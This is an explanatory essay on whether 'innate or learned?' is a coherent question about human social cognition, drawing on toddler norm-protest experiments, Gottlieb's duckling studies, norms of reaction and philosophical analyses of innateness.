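# Is "innate or learned?" a well-posed question about human social cognition?

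## What is being asked when a social ability is called innate or learned?

Social cognition is the mental processes by which an individual perceives, understands, learns from and responds to others. In humans it includes imitating, working out what other people think and want, and following norms, the rules about what people in a group may, must and must not do. Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century over how much of it is instinct. Today, one camp holds that genetic evolution gave humans specialised mechanisms for social tasks. Another holds that children develop these mechanisms by interacting with other people, much as they learn to read. A third group, many of them in developmental biology and philosophy, doubts that "innate or learned?" is a proper question. An experiment with toddlers and a puppet shows why the dispute is hard to settle.

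### The puppet experiment

A child who copies an adult may think only "this is what people do with that thing", or may think "this is how it ought to be done". The copying looks the same in both cases, so Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gave children the chance to object to someone else's mistake.

Their first study tested 24 two-year-olds (about 26 months old) and 24 three-year-olds (about 36 months old), all native German speakers from urban daycare centres. In one of the games, an adult brought out a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together as a bat. She pushed the block into the gutter with the bat and called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated that as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a puppet called Max, controlled by a second experimenter,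 came back into the room, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions neutrally and named neither. Max said only that he would show the child something, then tipped the board as before. Each child did two tasks of each kind.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of protest. Normative protest used the vocabulary of rules ("No! It does not go like this!"). Imperative protest was a command, such as "Take the stick!", which might express only a preference. Three-year-olds showed more normative protest when tipping the board was a mistake than when it was not. Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference in normative protest. When the researchers also counted commands, children protested more at the mistake, and the effect did not differ reliably between the ages.

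That design left a gap, because children in the control condition had learned no rule at all. In a second study, every child learned the game, and Max then built with the blocks in the ordinary way. Only his announcement varied. He said either that he would dax too, or that he would not dax and would build instead. Twenty-four new three-year-olds protested more on both measures when he had said he would dax. Another 24 two-year-olds, who played simpler games, also protested more on the looser measure, but they hardly used normative words.

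Rakoczy and colleagues concluded that the three-year-olds understood how a game makes some acts correct and others mistaken, and that the two-year-olds perhaps had an early form of the same awareness. They did not say whether this understanding came from genes or experience. In a later review, Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) called such understanding "agent-neutral", meaning that the child thinks the rule applies to anyone who plays.

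Even this much calls for caution. Children who had readily corrected Max during the warm-up tasks also tended to protest more in the main tasks (a correlation of 0.46), so a silent child may have been shy rather than ignorant of the rules. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies of this type give limited evidence about how norms develop.

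### Two readings of the same protest

The readings of this question rely on several terms. A genotype is the set of genetic variants an organism carries. A trait is any feature of the organism, such as its height or its readiness to scold others. Development is the process through which traits arise and change over a lifetime, and it depends on both genes and surroundings. Individual learning comes from direct experience of the world, as when a child finds out that blocks slide down a tilted board. Social learning comes from watching, listening to or interacting with others. Genetic evolution is change in a population's genetic variants over generations, and cultural evolution is change over generations in what its members pass on socially. Natural selection can act on both genetic and cultural inheritance, keeping variants that do a job well.

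"Instinct" here means a specialised mental mechanism that suits its task mainly because of genetic evolution. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses "gadget" to mean a specialised mental mechanism that a child builds through social interaction and that cultural evolution has shaped.

The instinct reading of the protest draws on *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012), a chapter first published in 2006. It proposes that humans have innate mechanisms specialised for acquiring norms and putting them into practice, partly because every known society has norms and children reliably pick up the local ones early in life. On this view, the adult's demonstration triggers a mechanism for detecting rules. The mechanism stores the rule for daxing, registers that Max has broken it, and gives the child an urge to object. The child learned this rule within the last few minutes,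 but she did not have to learn how to treat something as a rule.

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts that people come to have specialised ways of thinking about norms, but she thinks they assemble them gradually, largely through conversation, and that toddlers protest before they have them. On her account, Max's act is unpleasant because it upsets the child's expectation, and it threatens the approval the child has learned to expect when things go the adult's way. The child has also found that saying "No!" and "must" changes what people do. Children use the same general kind of learning to find food or handle toys, and many other animals have it.

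The results do not show which of these accounts is right. The second study does rule out the crudest version of the learning account, on which children dislike any unfamiliar act, because Max built with the same blocks in both conditions. But a child who has linked the word "dax" with a particular sequence of moves will be surprised if Max says "I'm gonna dax as well" and then builds, but not if he first says he will build. A mechanism for detecting rules would produce the same pattern.

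Heyes thinks the instinct reading is unlikely because, she writes, children in these experiments see the act once, from one person, with no sign that it is approved. In the 2008 design, however, the adult named the correct action and treated the other as a slip, or, in the second study, taught the game and took turns playing it with the child. This weakens her argument against the instinct reading in this case, but it doesn't weaken her own account, because the fuller demonstration also gives children more information for general-purpose learning.

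Finding the same behaviour in more societies also does little to show whether it is innate or learned. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity* (2020) reports that children's responsiveness to unfamiliar norms develops along similar lines in eight diverse societies, and presents this as support for a shared psychology for responding to norms. Heyes argues against inferences from universality in general, because societies may arrive at roughly similar solutions if they face similar problems of cooperation and their members share the same general learning abilities. To tell whether a shared pattern is innate or learned, we also need evidence about what children had the opportunity to learn.

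### Three tests of a well-posed question

Critics of the question "innate or learned?" argue that better experiments would not help because the wording is at fault. This objection is more serious than saying that experiments have been inconclusive, which can happen even with a well-posed question. Three tests are enough to judge the objection.

The single-property test requires that each term in the question pick out one property. "Innate" clearly has trouble meeting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports that the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of the word. This ambiguity does harm when it leads people to infer one property from another. For example, a researcher might show that a trait is present at birth, call it innate, and then assume without further evidence that the environment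 has little effect on it. Bateson's work on imprinting, by which young birds become attached to a parent, showed that traits that appear early can be highly sensitive to particular features of the environment. "Learned" has a similar weakness. Both camps agree that the child learned how to dax, but they disagree about whether she also had to learn how to handle norms.

The comparison test requires that the answer not depend on an arbitrary choice of what to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about corn, similar to one by the philosopher Elliott Sober, and this is a simplified version. A corn plant of variety G2 grows with fertiliser E2. If we compare G2 with a shorter variety, G1, using E2 and an equally effective fertiliser, E1, every difference in height comes from the genes. If we instead compare G2 with a variety that always matches it in height, and replace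 E1 with a stronger fertiliser, every difference comes from the fertiliser. The original plant is the same in both comparisons, yet its height looks "genetic" in the first and "environmental" in the second.

As with the corn, whether genes explain a child's protest over daxing depends on the comparison. The 2008 experiment compared each child with herself under two conditions, so genetic differences could not explain any change in her behavior. If the same child were compared with a chimpanzee that had watched the same demonstration, genetic differences would presumably explain much of the difference between them. Both comparisons are legitimate, so someone who asks whether the protest is innate without naming a comparison hasn't specified which difference they want explained.

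The evidence test requires that some possible observation favour one answer over the other. In 1929 the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo denied that claims about heredity could pass this test. He argued that showing a behaviour to be hereditary would require finding a fixed pattern of action, the nervous mechanism that produces it, and a link from that mechanism to particular germ cells. He thought that no behaviours were fixed and that germ cells never act independently of their environment. He concluded that the idea of a hereditary trait was "an unverifiable abstraction which serves no scientific purpose whatever".

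Narrower claims are easier to test. Heyes suggests rewarding children, before the game, for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general-purpose learning drives the protest, children should then object when Max copies the adult. If a norm-specific mechanism drives it, the earlier rewards should make little difference. No dedicated experiments of this sort had been done when she wrote. If the protest did not reverse, children would seem to have some specialised way of handling norms by the age of three, but the result would not show whether genetic evolution had supplied it or whether they had built it unusually early with other people's help.

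### Four questions in one

The limit on that experiment arises because "is it innate?" can stand for at least four separate questions.

One question concerns the starting state, which is what the learner has before the relevant experience begins. Sripada and Stich would include machinery dedicated to norms. Heyes would include general abilities to learn and remember, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a sensitivity to social rewards. No one in this debate thinks the newborn mind is empty.

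A different question is what experience the ability needs. No trait develops without an environment, so a useful answer has to name the specific experiences. These might include hearing the game's name, seeing an adult treat a move as a mistake, or having years of conversations about what is fair. How common an ability is doesn't show what experience it needs. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that people everywhere believe that water quenches thirst, and few would call that belief innate.

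The question about history is how the ability came to be useful. An ability may suit its task because selection favoured certain genes, because people kept and passed on ways of thinking that worked, or because the individual learned by trial and error. Reading is very useful, but writing is too recent an invention for genetic evolution to have produced mechanisms dedicated to reading. The labels "instinct" and "gadget" mainly answer the question about history, although people often take them as answers to all four questions.

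The remaining question is how easily the ability can be changed, by bringing a child up differently or by retraining an adult. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained of a writer who had posited an instinct of pugnacity and inferred that war would always be necessary. That conclusion does not follow from the purpose of a trait. The opposite mistake is to suppose that people can easily unlearn anything they have learned. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who may have learned, through rewards and punishments, to stand when an adult came into the room. With enough repetition the response would have become a reflex, and they would have found it hard to stop even if told to.

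People readily conflate these questions. Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave non-experts descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song resisted environmental influence, whether the whole species shared it, and whether it served a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each feature independently made people more willing to call the song innate, though purpose had the weakest effect. A later study found a similar pattern among scientists, but it sampled fairly few of them.

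Separating the questions also clarifies what the puppet experiment showed. It is mainly evidence about experience, because it shows that a short demonstration, with some turns at playing, is enough to get a three-year-old to defend the rules of a new game. It cannot isolate her starting state, because she had already had three years of praise, correction and play. It did not test how readily training could change her protest, and it gives no direct evidence about whether genes or culture made her capable of it. Separating the questions also helps anyone designing a brain-like AGI (a hypothetical general AI whose learning and motivation algorithms would be similar in kind to those of the human brain) decide which social abilities to build in and which to leave to training.

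## Why do developmental systems theorists reject the division between genes and environment?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a social ability needs both genes and an environment. Developmental systems theorists also hold that each organism builds its traits anew from many interacting resources, including genes, temperature, parental care and its own activity, and that genes have no privileged role as the plan for those traits. If they are right, better experiments will never sort traits into genetic and environmental ones. Their view grew out of a long argument about animal behaviour, much of it about what experiments on young animals can show.

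### From Kuo to Lehrman

In 1929 Kuo denied that anyone could verify a claim about heredity, but his first complaint was more practical. He called instinct theory "finished psychology", because researchers who label a behaviour an instinct tend to stop looking for its causes. In 1921 he argued that this habit had led psychologists to overlook the early experiences that were mainly responsible for supposedly unlearned acts. He still allowed then that animals inherit some small units of action as raw material for useful behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that this brought back the concept he claimed to reject, and he responded by questioning the whole distinction between inherited and acquired traits. His first complaint doesn't depend on this later position, since someone can think that calling a behaviour an instinct ends research too early and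 still think that some traits depend on experience less than others do.

North American psychologists largely dropped the study of instinct after critics attacked it in the 1920s. In Europe, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen revived it around the time of the Second World War, when they founded ethology, the biological study of behaviour. They treated some behaviours as "fixed action patterns", units that biologists could compare across species as they compare bones. In their early work, they called a behaviour innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, and appeared fully formed and without practice in animals raised alone.

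Their main test was the deprivation experiment. A researcher might raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then record what it sings the following spring. Senohuk, in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, describes another example from Lorenz's work. A researcher raises a stickleback, a small fish, with no chance to learn that its rivals have red bellies, then shows it a red-bellied rival or a dummy. If the fish fights in the way typical of its species, Lorenz concludes that it has some innate information.

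The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in his 1953 paper "A critique of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinctive behavior". He collected studies, some of them Kuo's, which showed that certain fixed action patterns need feedback from the environment to develop, even though the whole species has them and they appear in animals raised in isolation. He also argued that a deprivation experiment can show only that a behaviour develops without the factors the researcher removed, not that it is innate.

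No experimenter can remove the whole environment. The isolated stickleback still has light, water, food and the feel of its own movements. If it attacks the dummy, we learn that it didn't need to see a red-bellied rival first, but not what the behavior depends on. If it doesn't attack, it's hard to tell whether it needed to see a rival or whether isolation left it too unhealthy or frightened to fight.

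Tinbergen accepted the point. In 1963 he called the use of "innate" for behaviours "heuristically harmful" and wrote of deprivation experiments that "the conclusion can only be formulated correctly in negative terms". Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, agrees that Tinbergen conceded much of the criticism. Also in 1963, Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into questions about its immediate causes, development, function and evolution, so a researcher who has shown what a behaviour is for still has to find out how it develops. Lorenz kept the word "innate" but applied it to the information behind a behaviour, not to the behaviour itself.

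### Gottlieb's ducklings

The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb studied a behaviour that looks innate by the ethologists' standards but depends on a particular experience. A mallard mother uses an assembly call to make her ducklings follow her out of the nest. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) describes mallard and wood ducklings that hatched in incubators and had never heard a mother. When they heard the calls of both species at the same time, they approached their own species' call. The mallards responded to a rate of about four notes a second, and the wood ducklings to a falling pitch at around 1,200 hertz.

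Gottlieb investigated whether this preference, which a researcher might have called innate, depended on what the ducklings had already heard. Ducklings begin to call before they hatch, and their calls share, in an abstract way, the features that attract them to their mother's call. When Gottlieb prevented ducklings from hearing their own calls and those of their siblings, they did not show the usual strong preference for their own species. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, a more recent discussion of research on sex and gender, reports that muting the ducklings "eliminated" the preference. In his own summary, Gottlieb wrote more cautiously that they lost their usual high selectivity, which leaves open whether a weaker preference remained.

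The rate of the call also matters. Mallard embryos developed the preference when experimenters played them the call at four notes a second, but exposure at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second was no more effective than silence. Ducklings normally hear these sounds in the egg, but hearing the call after hatching worked as well, provided that 48 hours passed before the test.

Gottlieb then asked whether the same experience also stops ducklings from forming other attachments. In 1987 he had got muted mallards to prefer the maternal call of a chicken or a wood duck, but he had tested those two calls against each other. A harder test included the mallard mother's call. Ducklings that had not heard the contact call that mallard ducklings make could still become attached to another species' maternal call, even when the mallard maternal call was playing at the same time. Gottlieb wrote that he had not believed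 this was possible. Hearing the contact call normally protects ducklings against such attachments. Many psychologists had credited this kind of buffering, or "canalization", to genes alone.

These experiments show that a single deprivation can mislead. Ducklings from mallard eggs incubated in isolation still strongly prefer the mallard call, but each has heard its own calls. An experimenter who stopped at that result might wrongly conclude that hearing duckling calls has no effect. Even Tinbergen's negative conclusion therefore needs care, because an experience may be unnecessary only when another can have the same effect.

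The experiments do not show that genes are unimportant. Genetic differences are the obvious explanation for why mallards and wood ducks hatched in similar incubators prefer different calls, perhaps partly because these differences give the two species different voices. But an animal that has never met its mother may still need experience to recognise her call, as the ducklings did. With human infants, too, it is tempting to infer that an ability doesn't depend on experience, since nobody has a full record of what a newborn has already heard and felt.

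### Rebuilding traits in each generation

Gottlieb drew a general theory from work of this kind. In *Probabilistic epigenesis*, Gottlieb (2007) argues that neural structures begin to work before they are finished, and that their activity helps to shape them. On the older view, genes build the nervous system, which starts to work only when it is mature. In his theory, genes, neural activity, behaviour and the environment all influence one another. DNA cannot switch itself on or off, and some of the signals that do so start outside the body. In canaries and zebra finches, for example, hearing their own species' song increases the amount of messenger RNA (the working copies that cells make of genes) in the forebrain.

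The psychologist Susan Oyama made a related criticism of the idea that genes are a blueprint. Meunier and Reynaud (2017) report in *The Innate Plasticity of Bodies and Minds* that she thought the analogy assumes development is regular when it ought to explain how that regularity arises. They also cite the biologist H. Frederik Nijhout, who objected to the related idea of a genetic program. A program has to contain the order of its steps, but in development the order in which genes become active emerges from interactions among cells and their surroundings.

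Developmental systems theorists therefore say that parents pass on resources for building a trait, and that each generation builds the trait again. The ducklings, for example, receive genes, an egg and conditions in which an embryo can call and hear itself. Together these reliably produce a preference for their mother's call, so the ducklings do not need to receive the preference ready-made.

According to the parity thesis, whatever makes genes "informative" about traits is also true of some environmental causes. The thesis is a reply to the objection that genes are still special because they contain information about the finished trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to Oyama and to Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, and uses the development of sex as its example.

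In humans, a Y chromosome carries information about sex as smoke carries information about fire, because we can predict either one from the other. In many reptiles, eggs with the same genes become male or female depending on incubation temperature, so temperature predicts sex in the same way. In other reptiles, sex normally depends on genes, but an environmental signal can override them.

Even if information requires a purpose as well as prediction, both genes and environment can carry it, because natural selection can give purposes to both. Selection shaped SRY, a region of the Y chromosome, to make males, which might be why we should say that it carries information. But selection also shaped how some reptile parents manage the temperature of their eggs, such as by building nests of rotting vegetation, so the heat of such a nest has a purpose in the same sense.

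Genes do differ from environmental factors such as a warm nest in one respect, because a stretch of DNA can literally code for the order of amino acids in a protein. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that genes code for nothing beyond this. A protein may go on to affect a child's brain and behaviour, but saying that the gene codes for those effects confuses coding with causing. So this difference doesn't show that any gene contains a description of how to follow norms.

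### Two genotypes in two environments

Even if genes are not a plan, we might still want to know how much they contribute to a trait. Biologists approach this with the norm of reaction, a function that describes how the trait produced by a genotype varies with the environment. Woltereck introduced the idea in 1909, when he raised three varieties of a small freshwater crustacean on three levels of nutrition and measured the height of their heads. The curve of head height against nutrition was very different for each variety.

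The table gives invented heights, in centimetres, for two plant genotypes in two soils. The first pair of columns shows an additive case and the second pair a crossing case.

| | Additive: poor soil | Additive: rich soil | Crossing: poor soil | Crossing: rich soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| Genotype 2 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 10 |

In the additive case, genotype 2 is always 3 cm taller than genotype 1, and rich soil always adds 4 cm. In the crossing case, the genotype that does better in poor soil does worse in rich soil.

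In the additive case, the 3 cm attributed to genes and the 4 cm attributed to soil are differences between the 17 cm plant and other plants, not parts of its own height. They also leave 10 cm that are attributed to neither. To divide up those 10 cm, we would have to grow a plant with no genes or no environment, which is impossible. Sober makes the same point by saying that genes and environment do not each supply "height particles" that we could count separately. The question of how much of an individual's height is due to genes therefore has no answer, even when the two effects simply add up.

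The question does have an answer for a population, if we ask how much of the variation in height is associated with differences in genes. Statisticians measure variation with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the two genotypes are equally common and half the plants of each grow in each soil. In the additive case, genotype then contributes 2.25 to the variance and soil contributes 4, so genes account for 2.25 out of 6.25, or 36 per cent.

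Now suppose that nine-tenths of the plants of each genotype grow in poor soil. Genotype still contributes 2.25, but soil now contributes only 1.44, because most of the plants share the same conditions. Genes now account for 61 per cent of the variation, although neither the genes nor the way each genotype responds to soil has changed. The corn example showed that the answer can change when a researcher compares different varieties or fertilisers. Here it changes because a larger share of the plants grow in poor soil.

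In the crossing case, if the plants are again spread evenly, each genotype has an average height of 13 cm, and so does each soil. The calculation therefore attributes none of the variation to genotype or soil alone, and all of it to the combination. Yet a researcher who looked only at plants in poor soil would find that genotype explained every difference in height. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that real norms of reaction are likely to be non-additive, meaning that the effect of a gene usually depends on the environment.

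Gottlieb gives the example of a study that compared rhesus monkeys with short and long variants of a gene involved in handling serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The variants made no difference to serotonin levels among monkeys raised by their mothers, but among monkeys raised with peers, those with the short variant had lower levels. Results like this can be unreliable. Gottlieb acknowledges that a later study failed to replicate a well-known human study, which had linked a gene variant to antisocial behaviour mainly in people who had suffered severe maltreatment as children. Researchers have to find out case by case how often genes and environments combine in this way.

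Critics of the innate/learned distinction often use "interaction" to mean that every trait needs both genes and an environment, while statisticians use it to mean that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The additive plants need both genes and soil, but the two do not interact in the statistician's sense. So the fact that every trait needs both does not show that Lewontin was right about the shape of most norms of reaction. The philosopher James Tabery thinks that many arguments over nature and nurture come from this difference between researchers who divide up variation and researchers who trace the mechanisms of development.

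Dividing up variation is also of little use for abilities that everyone has. Few people would deny that having one head is innate, but all humans have one head, so there is no difference for genes to explain. Similarly, if nearly every child comes to treat some actions as mistakes, statistics about differences between children will not show where that ability comes from.

The norm of reaction does allow a limited kind of genetic determination. If a genotype produces the same outcome across a stated range of environments, its line on the graph is flat over that range. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that some genetic diseases are like this, since they may develop in every environment except one that doctors have arranged to treat them. Such a claim is testable as long as it specifies the range.

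### Do all causes count alike?

An obvious reply to developmental systems theorists is that causes can all be necessary without being alike. A mallard duckling needs both oxygen and the right kind of call to develop normally, but depriving the embryo of oxygen would kill or damage it, whereas depriving it of the call affects which mother it follows. Gottlieb's own experiments depend on distinguishing between such causes. This reply defeats the claim that all causes matter equally, but not the parity thesis, which is only that the line between more and less informative causes does not match the line between genes and environment.

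Information theory offers a way to measure the difference. If C is a cause and T is a trait, the information that C gives about T is

I(C; T) = H(T) − H(T | C)

Here H(T) is our uncertainty about the trait before we know the state of the cause, and H(T | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. Uncertainty, measured in bits, is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely outcomes give one bit, and eight give three. For the result to measure causation and not just correlation, the experimenter has to set the cause, as Gottlieb did when he controlled what ducklings heard.

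In an idealised reptile, warm eggs become one sex and cool eggs the other. If an experimenter warms half of a batch of genetically identical eggs and cools the rest, temperature supplies one bit of information about sex and genes supply none. In an idealised mammal, chromosomes would supply the one bit and temperature none. Measuring information this way distinguishes sharply between genes and environment, but which of them supplies the information depends on the species.

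Genes may still be more specific causes than other factors for some effects. A gene with eight variants that each make a different protein could supply up to three bits about which protein a cell makes, while an on-off signal could supply at most one. That is a good reason to treat DNA as an unusually specific cause of proteins, but it doesn't settle which causes are most specific for a social ability, because a protein affects behaviour only through a long series of further steps. *Probabilistic Epigenetics* aims to give Gottlieb's theory an information-theoretic framework, partly to make ideas such as plasticity and robustness more precise.

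Researchers still have to choose a comparison when they measure in bits. If every egg in the reptile experiment had been equally warm, temperature would have supplied no information about sex. To use the formula, researchers must specify which values of the cause they are considering and how common each one is, but the formula cannot determine which values they ought to consider.

Another reply is to distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. An instructive cause shapes an outcome, while a permissive cause has to be present for the outcome to occur but its details do not shape it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Slobodan Perovic and Ljiljana Radenovic use this distinction to argue that the two sides are often talking about different things. Psychologists who call an ability innate usually mean that children already have mental structures that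 determine how they respond to a new experience. Developmental systems theorists usually want to show that environments help build such structures. Both could be right, because the experiences that build a structure may come long before the ones the psychologist studies.

One example is a study of how children understand words such as "uncle". Young children think of an uncle in terms of what he looks like. At around the age of four, they come to understand the kinship terms of their language properly, all at once. This happens at about the same age across very different kinship systems, which suggests that the details of the system do not drive the change. Children clearly need to hear kinship words, but hearing them may be only permissive, meaning that it allows this change without driving it.

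The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than "the change is innate", because children in different societies might share other experiences that prepare them for it, such as several years of conversation. The same words that are permissive for the timing of the change are also instructive for what children learn, since a child can learn which relatives count as uncles only from the people around her. We therefore have to ask whether a cause is permissive or instructive for a particular outcome. For the ducklings, the rate of the call mattered, so hearing it was more than a background condition.

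The most damaging objection seems to be that a theory in which everything affects everything explains nothing. A diagram with arrows running both ways between genes, brain, behaviour and environment fits almost any result. Gottlieb's writing gives this objection some support. In his 1991 article he described the norm of reaction as "essentially nonpredictive", because nobody can know what effect a new environment will have until someone tries it. He also thought the limits genes place on development might be unknowable in practice.

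His experiments explained things much better than this. He named one sound, removed it, and predicted that ducklings would become open to the calls of other species. The general theory helped, since he thought to try the harder test only after he began to consider that ordinary experience might do some of the buffering. But the specific claim about the contact call is what explains the ducklings' behaviour. A developmental systems account of a human ability would have to be as specific, so a list of everything that might influence a child would not be enough.

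### What remains of the division

Meunier and Reynaud accept much of the criticism of genetic determinism but argue that flexibility itself needs specific mechanisms. They discuss a goat, described in 1942, that was born with paralysed forelegs and learned to move on its hind legs. Its hips, spine and many of its muscles grew into shapes more like those of two-legged mammals. Its genes had not fixed the shape of its hips, but its bones and muscles could adjust only because they already had ways of responding to the strains of walking. Meunier and Reynaud think that learning is similar, and they are willing to describe some basic learning capacities as innate.

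A developmental systems theorist could reply that those capacities also developed through earlier processes, as the ducklings' preference did. That is true, but we can still ask about a learner's starting state, as long as we say which point in development we are calling the start.

We cannot say how much of the toddler's scolding of the puppet is due to her genes. But we can ask whether children her age would still protest if adults had never corrected them, whether the details of adults' corrections affect which mistakes children object to, and whether children with different genotypes would respond differently to the same corrections. These questions have answers even though genes and environment are both involved in every case, and the answers people expect can depend on whether they think the toddler has a specialised mechanism for norms or has learned to treat rules as she does.

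## Does any definition of "innate" survive?

The answerable questions about the toddler do not contain the word "innate". Psychologists still use it, and several philosophers have tried to define it in a way that is consistent with what Lehrman and Gottlieb showed about development. A useful definition would pick out one property. It would also have to cover roughly what people already call innate, since otherwise it would only give an old name to a new idea.

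### From six meanings to eight properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes six quite different meanings of "innate" from a 1991 article by Bateson. A researcher who calls a trait innate might mean that it is present at birth, that differences in it come from genetic differences, that it adapted through evolution, that it stays the same throughout development, that every member of the species shares it, or that it is not learned.

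In *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), Mameli and Bateson examined 26 candidate definitions of "innate". They judged each one by how useful it would be to scientists and how well it matched ordinary usage, which they assessed from dictionaries and widespread intuitions rather than a survey.

If an innate trait is one that an organism never acquires, or one that needs only genes, then no feature of a grown animal is innate. Defining innate traits as those that genes influence, or those that are insensitive to some environmental factor, would include every trait. "Present at birth" does sort traits into two groups, but it misclassifies some of them, because babies can learn before they are born and much of the sexual and parental behaviour that people call innate appears only in adults.

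Another candidate is high heritability, which means that genetic differences account for most of the variation in a population. Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, imagines that the only people without opposable thumbs are those whose mothers took a harmful drug during pregnancy. The variation in thumbs would then come from the environment, so thumbs would have very low heritability and, by this definition, would not be innate. He also discusses a hypothetical adoption study in which the children's IQ scores correlate perfectly with those of their biological parents but average 20 points higher, matching the adoptive parents' average. IQ here is as heritable as a trait can be, yet the adoptive homes seem to have raised it.

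Mameli and Bateson removed definitions that relied on unclear ideas or were poorer versions of others, which left eight. They call the properties that these eight pick out "i-properties". Two of the definitions mention conditions to which a species is not evolutionarily adapted. For humans, these include Martian gravity and exposure in the womb to thalidomide, a drug that damages developing limbs.

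The table applies the eight i-properties to newborns' tendency to turn towards face-like patterns and to literacy. The entries for newborns are tentative, partly because they depend on what happens to animals raised without seeing faces.

| i-property | Turning towards face-like patterns | Literacy |
|---|---|---|
| It reliably appears at a particular stage of life | Yes | Only where children are taught to read |
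| Only conditions foreign to the species' evolution could produce a different trait in its place | Probably | No, since people evolved without writing |
| It comes neither from a mechanism for adjusting to different environments, such as learning, nor from conditions foreign to the species' evolution | Probably, unless experience in the womb produces it | No |
| Many useful traits depend on it | Perhaps | Yes, in literate societies |
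| An evolved mechanism protects its development against some changes in the environment | Not known | No |
| An evolved mechanism keeps it in place once it has developed | Not known | No |
| It is typical of the species | Probably | No |
| It spread through natural selection acting on genetic differences | Probably | No |

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed the fourth property, which he calls generative entrenchment, as a definition of innateness. He argues that when many other useful traits depend on a feature, natural selection will tend to make its development reliable. Literacy is an awkward case for this definition because people in literate societies need to read to acquire many other skills, but reading takes intense training and hardly anyone would call it innate.

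Mameli and Bateson also describe traits that have some of the properties and lack others. Without these examples, someone might keep the old distinction, since one of the two traits above may have most of the properties and the other has few. Ospreys, for example, catch live fish at the water's surface. This skill is typical of the species, appears at a regular stage of life and could well have spread because genetic differences made some birds better at it, but each osprey learns it through long practice. Human infants reliably begin to smile in the fifth or sixth week after birth, and social interaction and culture then greatly change how they smile. The smile therefore seems well protected while it develops but not afterwards.

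### Do the properties cluster?

A word that covers several properties can still be useful if those properties usually occur together. Biologists define a species by interbreeding, by similarity or by shared ancestry. Among many-celled organisms that reproduce sexually, these definitions mostly pick out the same groups, so the word "species" rarely misleads.

Mameli and Bateson describe how to find out whether "innate" is like this. Researchers would count how many i-properties each trait in a large sample has, then plot how common each score is. If the properties cluster, most traits will have nearly all of them or hardly any, and the graph will have two peaks. If the graph is roughly flat, in their words, "the dichotomy should die". The result might differ between domains, with two peaks for insect behaviour and a flat line for human cognition.

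They had no such count, and admitted they could not show that the properties fail to cluster. Their examples of ospreys and smiles show that one property can occur without another, but cases chosen for that purpose can't show how often this happens.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffiths argues that we should expect properties to cluster only if some process holds them together. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann believed that natural selection could shape only traits that come directly from germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, and that the environment merely disturbed development. On that view, adaptations would also be stable. But environments can also make development stable, as the duckling's own calls do, so the process Weismann described cannot explain why the properties would cluster. Mameli named the view that they do not cluster the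 "clutter hypothesis".

The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, however, argues that the properties do cluster if we look only at psychology and leave biology aside. Nicholas Shea's view is harder to place, because the encyclopedia lists him among those who doubt that there is a cluster, but his 2012 article is titled "Genetic representation explains the cluster of innateness-related properties".

There is some reason to expect that adaptations will often be typical of their species and fairly insensitive to the environment. In *Conceived This Way* (2018), Northcott and Piccinini point out that natural selection usually produces adaptations by favouring some starting materials over others, and that members of a species share many of those materials.

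A loose connection would not justify the inferences researchers draw from it. Mameli and Bateson criticise evolutionary psychologists who work out which mental structures would have helped people in the Pleistocene, when much of human evolution took place, and then conclude that these structures develop in all normal people today. Children now grow up in very different conditions, and selection may not have protected development against those changes. Even if selection favoured a mechanism for handling norms, we would still need evidence that it develops in a child whose parents never correct her.

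### What people take the word to mean

Griffiths suggests that people have long confused these properties, even if they don't reliably go together, because of how they think about species. People in many cultures assume that each species has an inner nature that explains how its members look and behave. Anyone who assumes this will treat one of the properties as a sign of that inner nature, and so as evidence of the others.

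The birdsong questionnaires grew out of this idea. In the first, Griffiths, Edouard Machery and Stefan Linquist (2009) varied three features, which they called "fixity" (resistance to environmental influence), "typicality" and "function". Fixity was enough to make non-experts call a song innate even when the other two were absent. In a 2011 study, the same group asked instead whether the song was "in the DNA", and concluded that people were drawing on the same concept.

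Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels (2013) ran the later study of scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scientists and non-scientists responded alike, although Knobe and Samuels had expected scientific training to make a difference. Machery and colleagues (2019) then reanalysed the scientists' answers by discipline and found no significant difference between psychologists, linguists and biologists. The biologists did rate the concept as less important to their field.

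The sample of scientists was small and was divided into three disciplines, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between them. All the questions were about birdsong, which biologists may know more about than linguists do. The questionnaires also show which features affect people's judgements, but not why. Griffiths's theory predicts these results, but people might also give these answers because they have noticed that the features often occur together.

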